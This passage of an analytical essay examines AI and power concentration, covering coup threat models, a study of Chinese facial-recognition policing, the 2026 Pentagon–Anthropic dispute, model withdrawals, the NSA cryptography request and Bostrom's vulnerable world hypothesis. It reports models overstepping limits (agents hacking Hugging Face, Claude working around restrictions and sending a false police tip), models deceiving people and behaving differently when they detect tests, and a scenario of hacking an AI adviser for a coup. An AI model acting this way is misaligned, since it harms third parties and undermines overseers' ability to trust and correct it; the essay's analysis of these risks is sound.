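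Governments may also act before a company becomes too strong. A reader called Linch replied to Cotra that full or partial nationalisation was much more likely. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) puts the chance that company leaders alone take control of humanity's future at only about 8 per cent, mainly because their own government could see the threat and stop them. In June 2026 an American export order led Anthropic to shut off its two most advanced models for everyone until officials lifted the controls. So the American government can still overpower a leading AI company. This makes a corporate coup less likely, but it might also let a president take over a company's technology.

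### Obstacles to an automated coup

Armies adopt new technology slowly. Steckler (2026) points out in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* that people operate most American military equipment and that it generally has no internet connection. As a company commander, he was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and other equipment. He says AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even if they had controlled the internet and the power grid. Most of the drones the army calls "AI-enabled" still have human pilots, and all of them need people to launch them. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the country's nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019.

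Steckler's arguments against a takeover by AI systems also apply to a human plotter who hopes to hack into an army. They apply less to a president who can order the army to buy robots. But replacing a large part of the force with robots would probably take years, which would give legislators time to object.

Software can spread much faster than weapons. According to CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026), the Pentagon's internal platform for generative AI gained 1.7 million users in about six months, more than 42 per cent of everyone in the defence department. One of Forethought's scenarios needs only this kind of software. In it, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and plotters hack it to tell everyone that the coup already has the army's support. The adviser would serve the same purpose as Singh's radio station. But using AI to process documents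 is very different from trusting it during a coup, and officers could still telephone one another.

Gunitsky, discussing an article he co-wrote with the security expert Bruce Schneier, gives another reason for doubt. A dictator who replaces officials with AI still needs engineers to maintain it, and cannot easily judge their work. The engineers could delay a warning or make a camera system fail while a rival marched on the capital. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the Russian government offered technology workers tax breaks for their firms, subsidised mortgages and exemption from conscription, because it could not easily replace them. Many autocracies would also have to rent AI from foreign companies, which would give foreign governments some influence over these regimes.

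A ruler who depends on engineers to maintain AI is still constrained, but much less than one who depends on a whole army and civil service. A few dozen engineers are easier to pay and watch than several hundred thousand soldiers. The constraint would disappear if AI became able to maintain itself, which one prominent AI researcher told Gunitsky he expected to happen soon.

Institutions can also resist, even in an autocracy. China's Zero Trust system compared information from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began scaling it back in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored. Established democracies have been good at preventing military coups, although there were more than 200 successful coups worldwide between 1950 and 2010. They have done less well against elected leaders who remove the checks on their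 power one at a time. Venezuela had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades, but most observers considered it authoritarian by 2020. AI could help such a leader with surveillance, propaganda or selective prosecution long before robots replaced any soldiers.

### Facial recognition in China

No one has yet staged an AI-enabled coup, so the case for expecting one still rests on prediction. There is better evidence that AI can help a government already in power. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), an important early study, examines facial recognition in China.

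Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman collected news reports of 9,267 protests, political demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They also searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for those with 7,837 companies that make facial recognition software, and found 28,023 contracts signed by police and other public security agencies. They could then compare unrest and purchases quarter by quarter in each prefecture, an administrative area usually centred on a city.

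Researchers found that police bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. An increase in unrest of one standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity typically varies, led police to buy about 0.2 standard deviations more in the following quarter. The comparison accounted for lasting differences between prefectures and for nationwide changes.

Something else, such as a local economic slump, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. The researchers therefore also looked at unrest that they could predict from the weather. People are less likely to gather in a thunderstorm, and a storm should not otherwise affect a police department's software budget. A statistical procedure selected the most useful predictors from 18 weather measurements, combined with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. This method showed a larger increase in purchases, about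 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

It was harder to find out whether the technology worked. Police buy more of it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition caused unrest. The researchers asked instead whether weather that usually brings people onto the streets had less effect where police had already bought more AI. In their basic estimate, with unrest and weather also in standard deviations,

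effect of favourable weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × *A*

where *A* is how far a prefecture's past purchases were above the average, in standard deviations. An extra standard deviation of police AI therefore reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter. The estimate is imprecise, and a rough 95 per cent interval runs from almost no reduction to about a half.

The reduction was at least half when police bought cameras as well as facial recognition. Cameras alone made no clear difference, presumably because somebody still had to identify the people in the pictures. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies also had no clear effect, which makes it less likely that the reduction occurred simply because prefectures with more police AI were better governed.

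The study measures how much AI weakened the effect of favourable weather on unrest, not how many protests it prevented in total. In average weather, prefectures with more police AI had almost the same amount of unrest as others. Censorship could distort the results if places that bought more AI also blocked more news. However, the study's counts of unrest were similar to those from Radio Free Asia, which the Chinese government does not control, and the results were similar for protests and less sensitive kinds of unrest. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

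They also found evidence that AI was replacing some police work. A year after buying it, police departments were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. Buying AI for repression also helped to develop the industry that supplied it. Within two years of a first police contract that followed unrest, a company produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49 per cent, including products for ordinary businesses.

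### Newer work on the limits of surveillance

The Chinese data end before the arrival of powerful chatbots and AI agents. Recent writers on AI and autocracy have mostly stressed the limits of surveillance. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* notes that the most digitally surveilled population in the world still protests, although surveillance may prevent some protests. This is consistent with the facial recognition study, which found that AI weakened, but did not eliminate, the effect of conditions that favour unrest.

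*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that better software cannot remove the trade-off between missing real opponents and flagging innocent people. In a city of a million people where 100 are secretly organising a revolt, a system that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else would flag about 10,000 innocent people. If the police set a higher threshold, so that the system wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent, the number of innocent suspects would fall to about 1,000, but the system might catch only 50 of the organisers. Arresting too many innocent people can provoke the unrest that the police wanted to prevent.

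Anastasopoulos and Lian say that China goes through cycles of strict control and sudden relaxation for this reason. Their example is the end of its "zero covid" policy after protests in late 2022. The protests show that harsh controls can cause a backlash, but they are weak evidence about software that predicts dissent, since the lockdowns were mainly health measures. Better data could also reduce both kinds of mistake, even if it never eliminates them. And a government that does not mind jailing thousands of innocent people can set a low threshold.

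In October, Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, added that police officers still have to arrest the opponents a ruler identifies, and they can shirk, disobey or change sides. Facial recognition is therefore most useful to a ruler whose police are willing to make arrests, and it cannot replace them if they refuse. A robot that could make arrests would remove the ruler's dependence on police, which is why Forethought is most worried about fully autonomous military systems.

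## Government control and model misbehaviour in the United States, 2026

Forethought's plan for preventing coups relies partly on AI companies limiting what a government can do with their models. In 2026 Anthropic tried to set two such limits, and the Pentagon labelled the company a security risk. The American government also forced two AI models off the market for almost three weeks, began vetting others before release, and reportedly asked companies to pause some of their research. That year OpenAI's models hacked another company, and Anthropic's models took actions nobody had intended on government websites.

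### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, February to October

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The two sides later failed to agree on how the military could use Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the Pentagon wanted it for "all lawful purposes", even in the most sensitive military and intelligence work.

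A promise to obey the law might not prevent mass surveillance. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that Dario Amodei accepted in January that the Constitution forbids mass surveillance, but thought AI could create situations the law does not cover. For example, if officials can lawfully buy a few suspects' location records, AI could let them follow the movements of nearly everyone. Amodei thought autonomous weapons had legitimate uses in defending democracies, but worried mainly that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

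In February President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) explains that the label lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar Anthropic's products from defence work.

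The government's main argument was that an army needs to know its equipment will work in battle, and Anthropic could change Claude after the army had come to rely on it. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) describes the Pentagon's claim that Anthropic might withdraw its product at any time because of the company's "ideological" views. A democratic argument also supports the Pentagon's position, since voters can remove a president who misuses the army but not a company's chief executive. Forethought also worries about companies that keep control of the AI they sell to armies.

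Anthropic had stated its limits openly, however, so the Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from someone else. The label did much more damage than ending the contract would have. According to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the company says it has lost billions of dollars in business. While government lawyers were defending the label in May, officials were working out how to adopt Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model, for cyber defence. This suggests that officials objected more to the company's conditions than to its technology.

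Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal court in San Francisco | Temporarily blocks the ban on government use of Claude |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court in Washington | Refuses to suspend the Pentagon's other designation |
| August | Federal court in San Francisco | Finds one designation unlawful and blocks the government-wide ban |
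| 25 September | Federal appeals court in Washington | Upholds the other designation by two votes to one |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the administration had illegally punished Anthropic for its views on AI safety. The majority in Washington rejected a similar claim. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. He also took seriously the risk that an over-restricted model could shut down and cause an important operation to fail, which made a danger of the technology a reason to free the government from its supplier's limits.

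The judges in Washington were reluctant to overrule the military. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that two of the three judges at the May hearing questioned whether they could legally second-guess Hegseth. In an April order quoted in *US court refuses to stay Pentagon’s ‘supply-chain risk’ blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the court had weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the military gets its AI. That comparison does not account for the people the military might watch.

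The split rulings left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but free to work with other agencies. MeriTalk noted in April that defence contractors could still use Claude for their other customers. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

The government made it very expensive for a company to refuse its terms, but it did not gain control of Claude, which the Pentagon stopped using. Anthropic's refusal may not protect the public much, because another company could supply a similar model without the limits. If five companies could do the job, and each had an independent 70 per cent chance of insisting on a limit, the chance that all five would insist is only 17 per cent. The true chance is probably lower now that the others have seen what happened to Anthropic. A law that applied to every supplier would protect the public more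 reliably.

### The school strike in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, as the dispute was reaching a crisis. Maven, a Palantir system that uses AI to help the military find and choose targets, helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) describes press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its own findings by late November.

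Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision on a strike, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this one.

If the cause was an old record that still showed the school as a military building, human planners could have made the same mistake without AI. But AI might have made such a mistake more likely to go unnoticed by producing targets faster than people could check them. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, so twenty teams working around the clock would have had about 29 minutes to check each one, unless they had checked many of them before the war. If 1 in 200 targets was wrong, there would have been five wrong strikes a day.

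Over-reliance of this kind would be passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions because they trust a system. But the technology would not be the only cause, because a government had chosen to go to war and to strike at that pace. Anthropic's two limits would probably not have prevented the strike, because a weapon is not fully autonomous if a person approves each attack.

### The withdrawal order and early access, June to October

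On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on the security risks of advanced AI. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that the order told the national security agencies to build a classified test of how good models are at hacking, then design a framework under which developers could volunteer unreleased models for assessment. The government would get access up to 30 days before release. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that one clause rules out "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", although a compulsory system would need just such a classified test.

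Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was the version open to the public (Brennan Center, 2026). Anthropic withdrew both models for all users, presumably because it could not check each user's nationality, and restored them on 1 July.

The administration feared that people would use the models for cyberattacks. Intelligence agencies from the United States and its closest allies warned in June that AI-powered attacks on advanced systems might be months away, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. If officials believed that, they had a good reason to act before the models spread further. An export order takes effect at once, while Congress might take a year or more to pass a new law.

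Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models but objected to how the government had done it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result arbitrary and after the fact. Commentary in Transformer also raised the suspicion that the order was another round of the Pentagon dispute. That may have played a part, but officials were evidently worried about more than one company. On 26 June OpenAI, which had no such quarrel with the Pentagon, confirmed that it was limiting its GPT-5.6 models to users vetted by the government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says that OpenAI did so under pressure from the administration.

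Critics objected mainly to the lack of rules. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, described an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for approving models, PYMNTS reported. He blamed officials who had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts they needed. The government reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Lawfare reached a similar conclusion in October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

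On 29 September six companies signed a White House accord, promising independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took this to mean that the United States would stick to self-regulation. But VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and that the National Security Agency (NSA) examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows. The NSA breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. VandeHei thinks no other federal agency has the skill and staff to test the best models, and considers the arrangement smart and proactive.

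The power to block dangerous products is ordinary. Medicines regulators have had it for decades, but they publish their standards, and companies can challenge their decisions in court. There is good reason to keep parts of a hacking test secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to score just below the threshold, but it is harder to justify hiding who makes the decision or how a company can appeal. A president could use a secret process to punish critics or favour friends, and courts and voters would struggle to detect this.

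Early government access has a more mixed effect. Without it, a company's leaders could have the exclusive access that Forethought fears. Government testing gives a second party some knowledge of what the model can do. But if the executive branch is the only other party with access, its leaders gain an advantage over Congress and their political opponents. Forethought's proposal to share access among several trusted bodies would reduce that advantage.

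Stratfor adds that these controls could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals. The government was therefore giving up some of its lead over China to reduce the risk of cyberattacks, even though its public slogan was about winning the race.

### The cryptography request, summer to December

VandeHei reports that at least three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google, privately told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. Encryption scrambles bank transfers, private messages and military orders so that only someone with the right key can read them. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

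*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) describes a New York Times report that the NSA asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research. The agency reportedly wanted any further research kept within a small team that coordinated closely with it. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the results and use them to break encryption. It is unclear whether every company paused. On 8 December, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the agency was disputing these accounts.

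On 2 December, the NSA publicly called for a much faster move to *post-quantum cryptography*, newer methods meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Officials said the same day that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) recounts that cryptocurrency prices fell sharply anyway, and that an unnamed official later had to assure people they did not need to hoard food.

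On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some current encryption while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. The weaknesses do not affect the official post-quantum standards. Both companies had restricted access to the findings and were strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop attacks. They also planned to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

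OpenAI and Anthropic did not announce a pause in their cryptography research. They argued that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discovery. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that neither the companies nor the government has identified the affected methods, or said whether the findings break those methods or only weaken them. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how large the danger is.

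A hypothetical example shows what a pause might achieve. Suppose foreign attackers will find a weakness without help in five years, and replacing the encryption takes three years once people know they have to.

- If nobody does the research, replacement starts only when the attacks do, and systems stay exposed for three years.
- If companies find the weakness now and warn everyone, replacement finishes two years before the attackers are ready.
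- If they warn everyone but a spy steals a working attack a year from now, systems are exposed for two years.

In this example, research is better than no research, even if someone steals it, because it warns people that they have to replace their encryption. Once everybody knows that, turning a weakness into a working attack may do little for defenders and gives spies something more valuable to steal. A pause is therefore easier to justify after the first discovery than before it. There is still a case for some further work, which could show which systems to replace first and whether the new encryption methods are sound. Anthropic had just published a theoretical attack on post-quantum methods, though independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical.

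The NSA's role could also concentrate power. If only a few researchers who work closely with the code-breaking agency understand a weakness in encryption, the agency may be able to read messages that everyone else thinks are private. Its public advice to change encryption counts against this suspicion, because it would lose any such advantage once people did so. But spies could still read messages they had already copied, and many organisations will be slow to change.

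Both sides cited one danger as a reason to accept the other. The NSA reportedly wanted fewer people to have the knowledge because it was dangerous. The companies wanted to keep producing it, partly because "American labs are not the only research labs", which is also the usual argument for racing to develop AI.

### Models that exceeded their instructions, July to October

In July OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, without OpenAI intending it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted in its August report on the incident that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published its own investigation of how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. The hack was probably the incident Amodei cited in September when he called for slower development, although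 he thought the damage was small.

Rendall and colleagues cite both reports, and another from the UK AI Security Institute, as evidence that AI systems will knowingly break rules to obtain a reward. Developers train many models by rewarding them for results. A model trained this way can learn to treat a restriction as an obstacle to the result. It can then do something its developers have forbidden without any hostility to people or any long-term plan.

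On 9 October, Anthropic published a similar account of its own models, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and everyday work inside the company, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by the US government. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic described the effects as minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal tests.

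In one of these cases, in July, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police received it as spam. They were angrier that Anthropic took two months to find and report the tip, a delay they called "unacceptable". In that time, a more convincing false tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person.

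As with laboratory accidents, a count of reported incidents cannot show how often models misbehave. Ten incidents would be alarming in a thousand tasks, but might be fewer than human employees would cause in a hundred million. Ranking companies by such counts would also penalize those that search their records most carefully.

These incidents count as loss of control only under the looser definition, because the companies could still stop the models and cut off their internet access. There is no sign that the models gained any lasting power.

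### How much the incidents should change anyone's mind

Small incidents are evidence of a larger danger only if they are more likely when that danger is real. Suppose that at the start of 2026 someone saw a 10 per cent chance that humans would eventually lose control of AI for good. If this was going to happen, incidents like those of July would almost certainly come first, say with a probability of 95 per cent. But they might also be common in a world where developers stay in control and fix faults as they find them. If their probability in that world is 80 per cent, the new estimate should be

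(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 12 per cent

If well-controlled AI would produce such incidents only 30 per cent of the time, the estimate rises to 26 per cent. Much of the disagreement about these reports is about how often well-controlled AI would produce such incidents. People who expect all new software to have faults will find little new in the reports, while those who believed that developers could already keep their models within bounds should be much more worried.

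The same reasoning applies to the government. A president who will always respect the Constitution might still use export controls in an emergency, so the June order is weak evidence about the chance of a dictatorship. Keeping the rules secret is stronger evidence of a problem, because an accountable government has less reason to hide them.

Disobeying a court would be even stronger evidence. In early September, shortly after Judge Lin had ruled for Anthropic, a senior Pentagon official announced that the company was "still" a supply-chain risk. The second designation, under a different law, was still in force, so the Pentagon could keep Anthropic out of defence work without disobeying her. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) nevertheless presented the announcement as contradicting the judge.

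The evidence on harm is also uneven. Companies reported little damage from the models that exceeded their instructions. The Minab strike killed about 120 children, and if AI contributed to it, the system was probably doing what the military had asked. This is a reason to take harm from obedient AI seriously, but it does not show that such harm will always be greater than harm from disobedient AI. The military used AI on a huge scale in the war, while most of the misbehaving models were in tests or ordinary office work.

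### The shelved model and the unreleased ones, September to November

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. It dropped the plan after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

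This is the year's best evidence that a company will give up a release for safety, even when it has close competitors. It also shows that tests can detect some bad behaviour before it reaches the public. But Rendall and colleagues point out that the most advanced models can often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently when they do. Failing an alignment test therefore gives the developer useful information, but a model that passes may either be safe or have detected the test.

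On 24 November, Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). In internal tests, both companies had found it hard to contain or control models far more powerful than their public ones. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training such models altogether.

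These employees have seen evidence that outsiders have not, and many would presumably earn more if their company released its best models, so their warnings deserve some weight. But Axios did not report how many held each view, and worried employees may be more willing than their colleagues to talk to a journalist.

Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse, but it would give the company's leaders sole access to the most capable AI in the world, perhaps for years. A hidden loyalty in a model would also be harder to detect, because fewer outsiders would use the model and notice odd behaviour. Keeping a model internal would not necessarily prevent accidents either, since Claude took some of its unintended actions during internal use. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that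 the company might slow down or hold back instead.

Slowing down is the only one of these options that does not leave a very powerful model in a few people's hands. A company that has already trained such a model could delete it or lock it away, but the company could then no longer study it, and a competitor might soon have something similar. The company could also let several outside bodies examine the model without releasing it. The NSA already does some of this, but it does not publish its findings, and it answers to a president whose administration, according to Judge Lin, punished Anthropic for its views.

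## Proposals for a single authority over a dangerous technology

By late 2026 the American government was vetting AI models under rules it had not published. Some writers would go much further and put a dangerous technology under one authority, because they think it would do more harm if many actors controlled it. The Baruch Plan was an early proposal of this kind, but it dealt with a single weapon made from scarce materials. Nick Bostrom has argued for a single authority over dangerous technology in general.

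### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey balls are mixed or moderately harmful ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. Once drawn, a ball cannot be put back.

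His main example is an alternative history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. In his scenario, physicists could not keep the secret for long, and governments could not get rid of all the glass and metal. Sooner or later someone would destroy a city out of hatred or curiosity, or for ransom, and others would follow.

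Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests conflict, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

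Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which the world could be vulnerable.

| Type | Example | Who or what causes the harm | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make | A few people who want mass destruction | Extremely effective policing in every country |
| 2a | A nuclear first strike that the attacker would survive | Powerful states with a reason to attack | An authority that can restrain states |
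| 2b | Much worse global warming | Huge numbers of people who each do slight damage | Rules that every state enforces |
| 0 | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Bad luck, even if everyone cooperates | More caution before anyone tries it |

A single authority would give little protection against honest scientific mistakes, because a world government's scientists could make them too. In 1954 American scientists expected one of their hydrogen bombs to explode with a force of 6 megatons, but it produced 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion.

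### Preventive policing and global governance

Bostrom considers several ways to make a vulnerable world safe. Stopping all invention would be unrealistic and itself a catastrophe, though banning particular lines of research could gain time. Changing people's motives would help less than it seems. He estimates that halving the number of people who want mass destruction might reduce the danger from weapons that are easy to make by only 5 or 10 per cent.

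Nobody knows how destructive such a weapon would be. One attacker would be enough to cause devastation if each could kill everyone, but it might take hundreds if each could destroy only a city. If the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere between one and a thousand on a logarithmic scale, halving the number of attackers lowers the chance of devastation by about 10 percentage points. If the scale runs to a million, the reduction is about 5 points.

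That leaves policing and government. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a necklace of cameras and microphones. He chose the Orwellian name deliberately. AI analyses the recordings and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

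Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few cities, the public would accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million is a plotter, the system would have to flag no more than one innocent person in 10,000 to achieve even that ratio.

Policing cannot stop a government from launching a first strike, and could make war worse by giving governments more control over their people. Bostrom therefore also wants an authority able to make states cooperate on matters of survival. It could order every country to dismantle its nuclear weapons, for example, and might keep some itself in case a country cheated. It could also compel states that value privacy to monitor their citizens. In Bostrom's view, the authority would not have to be democratic. One superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency would be enough, so his proposal allows power to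 be concentrated in one state as a way to reduce the danger.

He thinks waiting for a clear threat would be risky, because a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond, while a surveillance system would take years to build.

### Whether attack is easier than defence

The argument needs a weapon that many people could use and that defences could not stop. The number of catastrophes to expect is

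successful attacks = people able to attack × share who try × share of attempts that succeed

If all eight billion people could attack and one in a million tried, there would be 8,000 attempts. Defences would have to stop about 99.99 per cent of them to keep the expected number of successes down to one. If only 10,000 specialists could make the weapon, the same willingness would produce an expected 0.01 attempts. (Surveillance would have to be just as reliable as the defences it replaced, since a plotter it missed would do the same damage.)

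Huemer (2020) argues that technology generally becomes more powerful for both good and harm, so in the long run it tends towards letting one person destroy everything cheaply. But the same trend should produce better vaccines and detectors, and it leads to disaster only if defence falls far enough behind. Bostrom allows for this. He says a vulnerability ends when affordable protection arrives, and he wants governments to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, but he doubts this would be enough where defence stays much harder than attack.

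The balance between attack and defence differs between fields. Nobody has found a reliable defence against a large nuclear attack, but post-quantum encryption is a defence that anyone can install. Aum Shinrikyo's failures show that wanting a biological weapon was not enough to produce one in the 1990s, though that may change. Opponents of a single authority need to show that adequate defences exist against every cheap weapon, while its supporters need only one that nobody can block. The hypothesis is therefore hard to dismiss, but that does not mean such a weapon is close.

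A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a response to Bostrom, points out that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only against particular threats, such as a germ that could kill billions after a single release. Bostrom does not say that governments should build the Panopticon now.

### Caplan's warning about world government

The economist Bryan Caplan had already raised a serious objection to this remedy in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), a chapter in a book that Bostrom co-edited. In a preview on Econlib (2005), he noted that the main totalitarian regimes had not lasted long. Hitler's ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Chinese government allowed a more normal life after Mao.

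Caplan asked whether totalitarian regimes were bound to soften or whether the world had been lucky. A totalitarian state needs successors as committed as its founders. It also has to let its future leaders learn from freer countries to keep up with them, but what those leaders learn can weaken their faith in the system. A world government would have no rivals, so it could shut out these influences. Technology might also solve the succession problem. One of Caplan's examples, quoted on Econlib, is a regime that uses genetic tests to protect itself from dissent.

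Bryan Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least a thousand years. In a post on Econlib (2008), he said he had never lost a night's sleep over the danger. But he warned that exaggerated fears of other disasters could become the reason for uniting the world, and that unification might be the greater threat.

Caplan's argument is much stronger against Bostrom's combination of universal surveillance and a power able to overrule every state than against a body that controlled only bomb material. The narrower body would not necessarily become a tyranny, because countries would remain free to compete in other ways and their future leaders could still see how foreigners lived. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* adds that people harmed by a world government could not escape by moving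 abroad. *Stable totalitarianism* points out that totalitarians could capture an institution that other people had built to prevent misuse.

Bostrom accepts that a captured world government might end political progress for good, and that building surveillance for emergencies would create a system for "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must consent before the system runs and officials see only the information they need. He also argues that a system built carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. Both ideas have some merit, but the consent requirement is useful only while those parties stay independent of an authority that can watch everyone, including them.

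Even if the authority increased the risk of tyranny, Bostrom thinks it might be worth having. If permanent tyranny is *k* times as bad as devastation, this is true when

fall in the chance of devastation > *k* × rise in the chance of permanent tyranny

Suppose an authority would cut the chance of devastation from 20 to 5 per cent but raise the chance of permanent tyranny from 1 to 3 per cent. Suppose also that permanent tyranny is *k* times as bad as devastation. The authority is then worth having only if *k* is below 7.5. Bostrom's definition of devastation includes disasters from which the survivors could recover, and *k* might be much higher for those. If the disaster would kill everyone, many people would put *k* at or below 1.

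### One Western project

One way to reduce the number of people who control advanced AI would be to merge all Western AGI projects, or close all but the leading one. These projects are mostly American. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, finds it very unclear whether having a single project would help, and tentatively concludes that it would do more harm than good.

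Merging the American companies' projects into one would end the race between them, but it could either ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling chips might give the United States a longer lead and more time for safety work. It might also prompt China to pool its own chips or try harder to steal the American model. A single project would be easier to guard than several, but it would also be a more attractive target.

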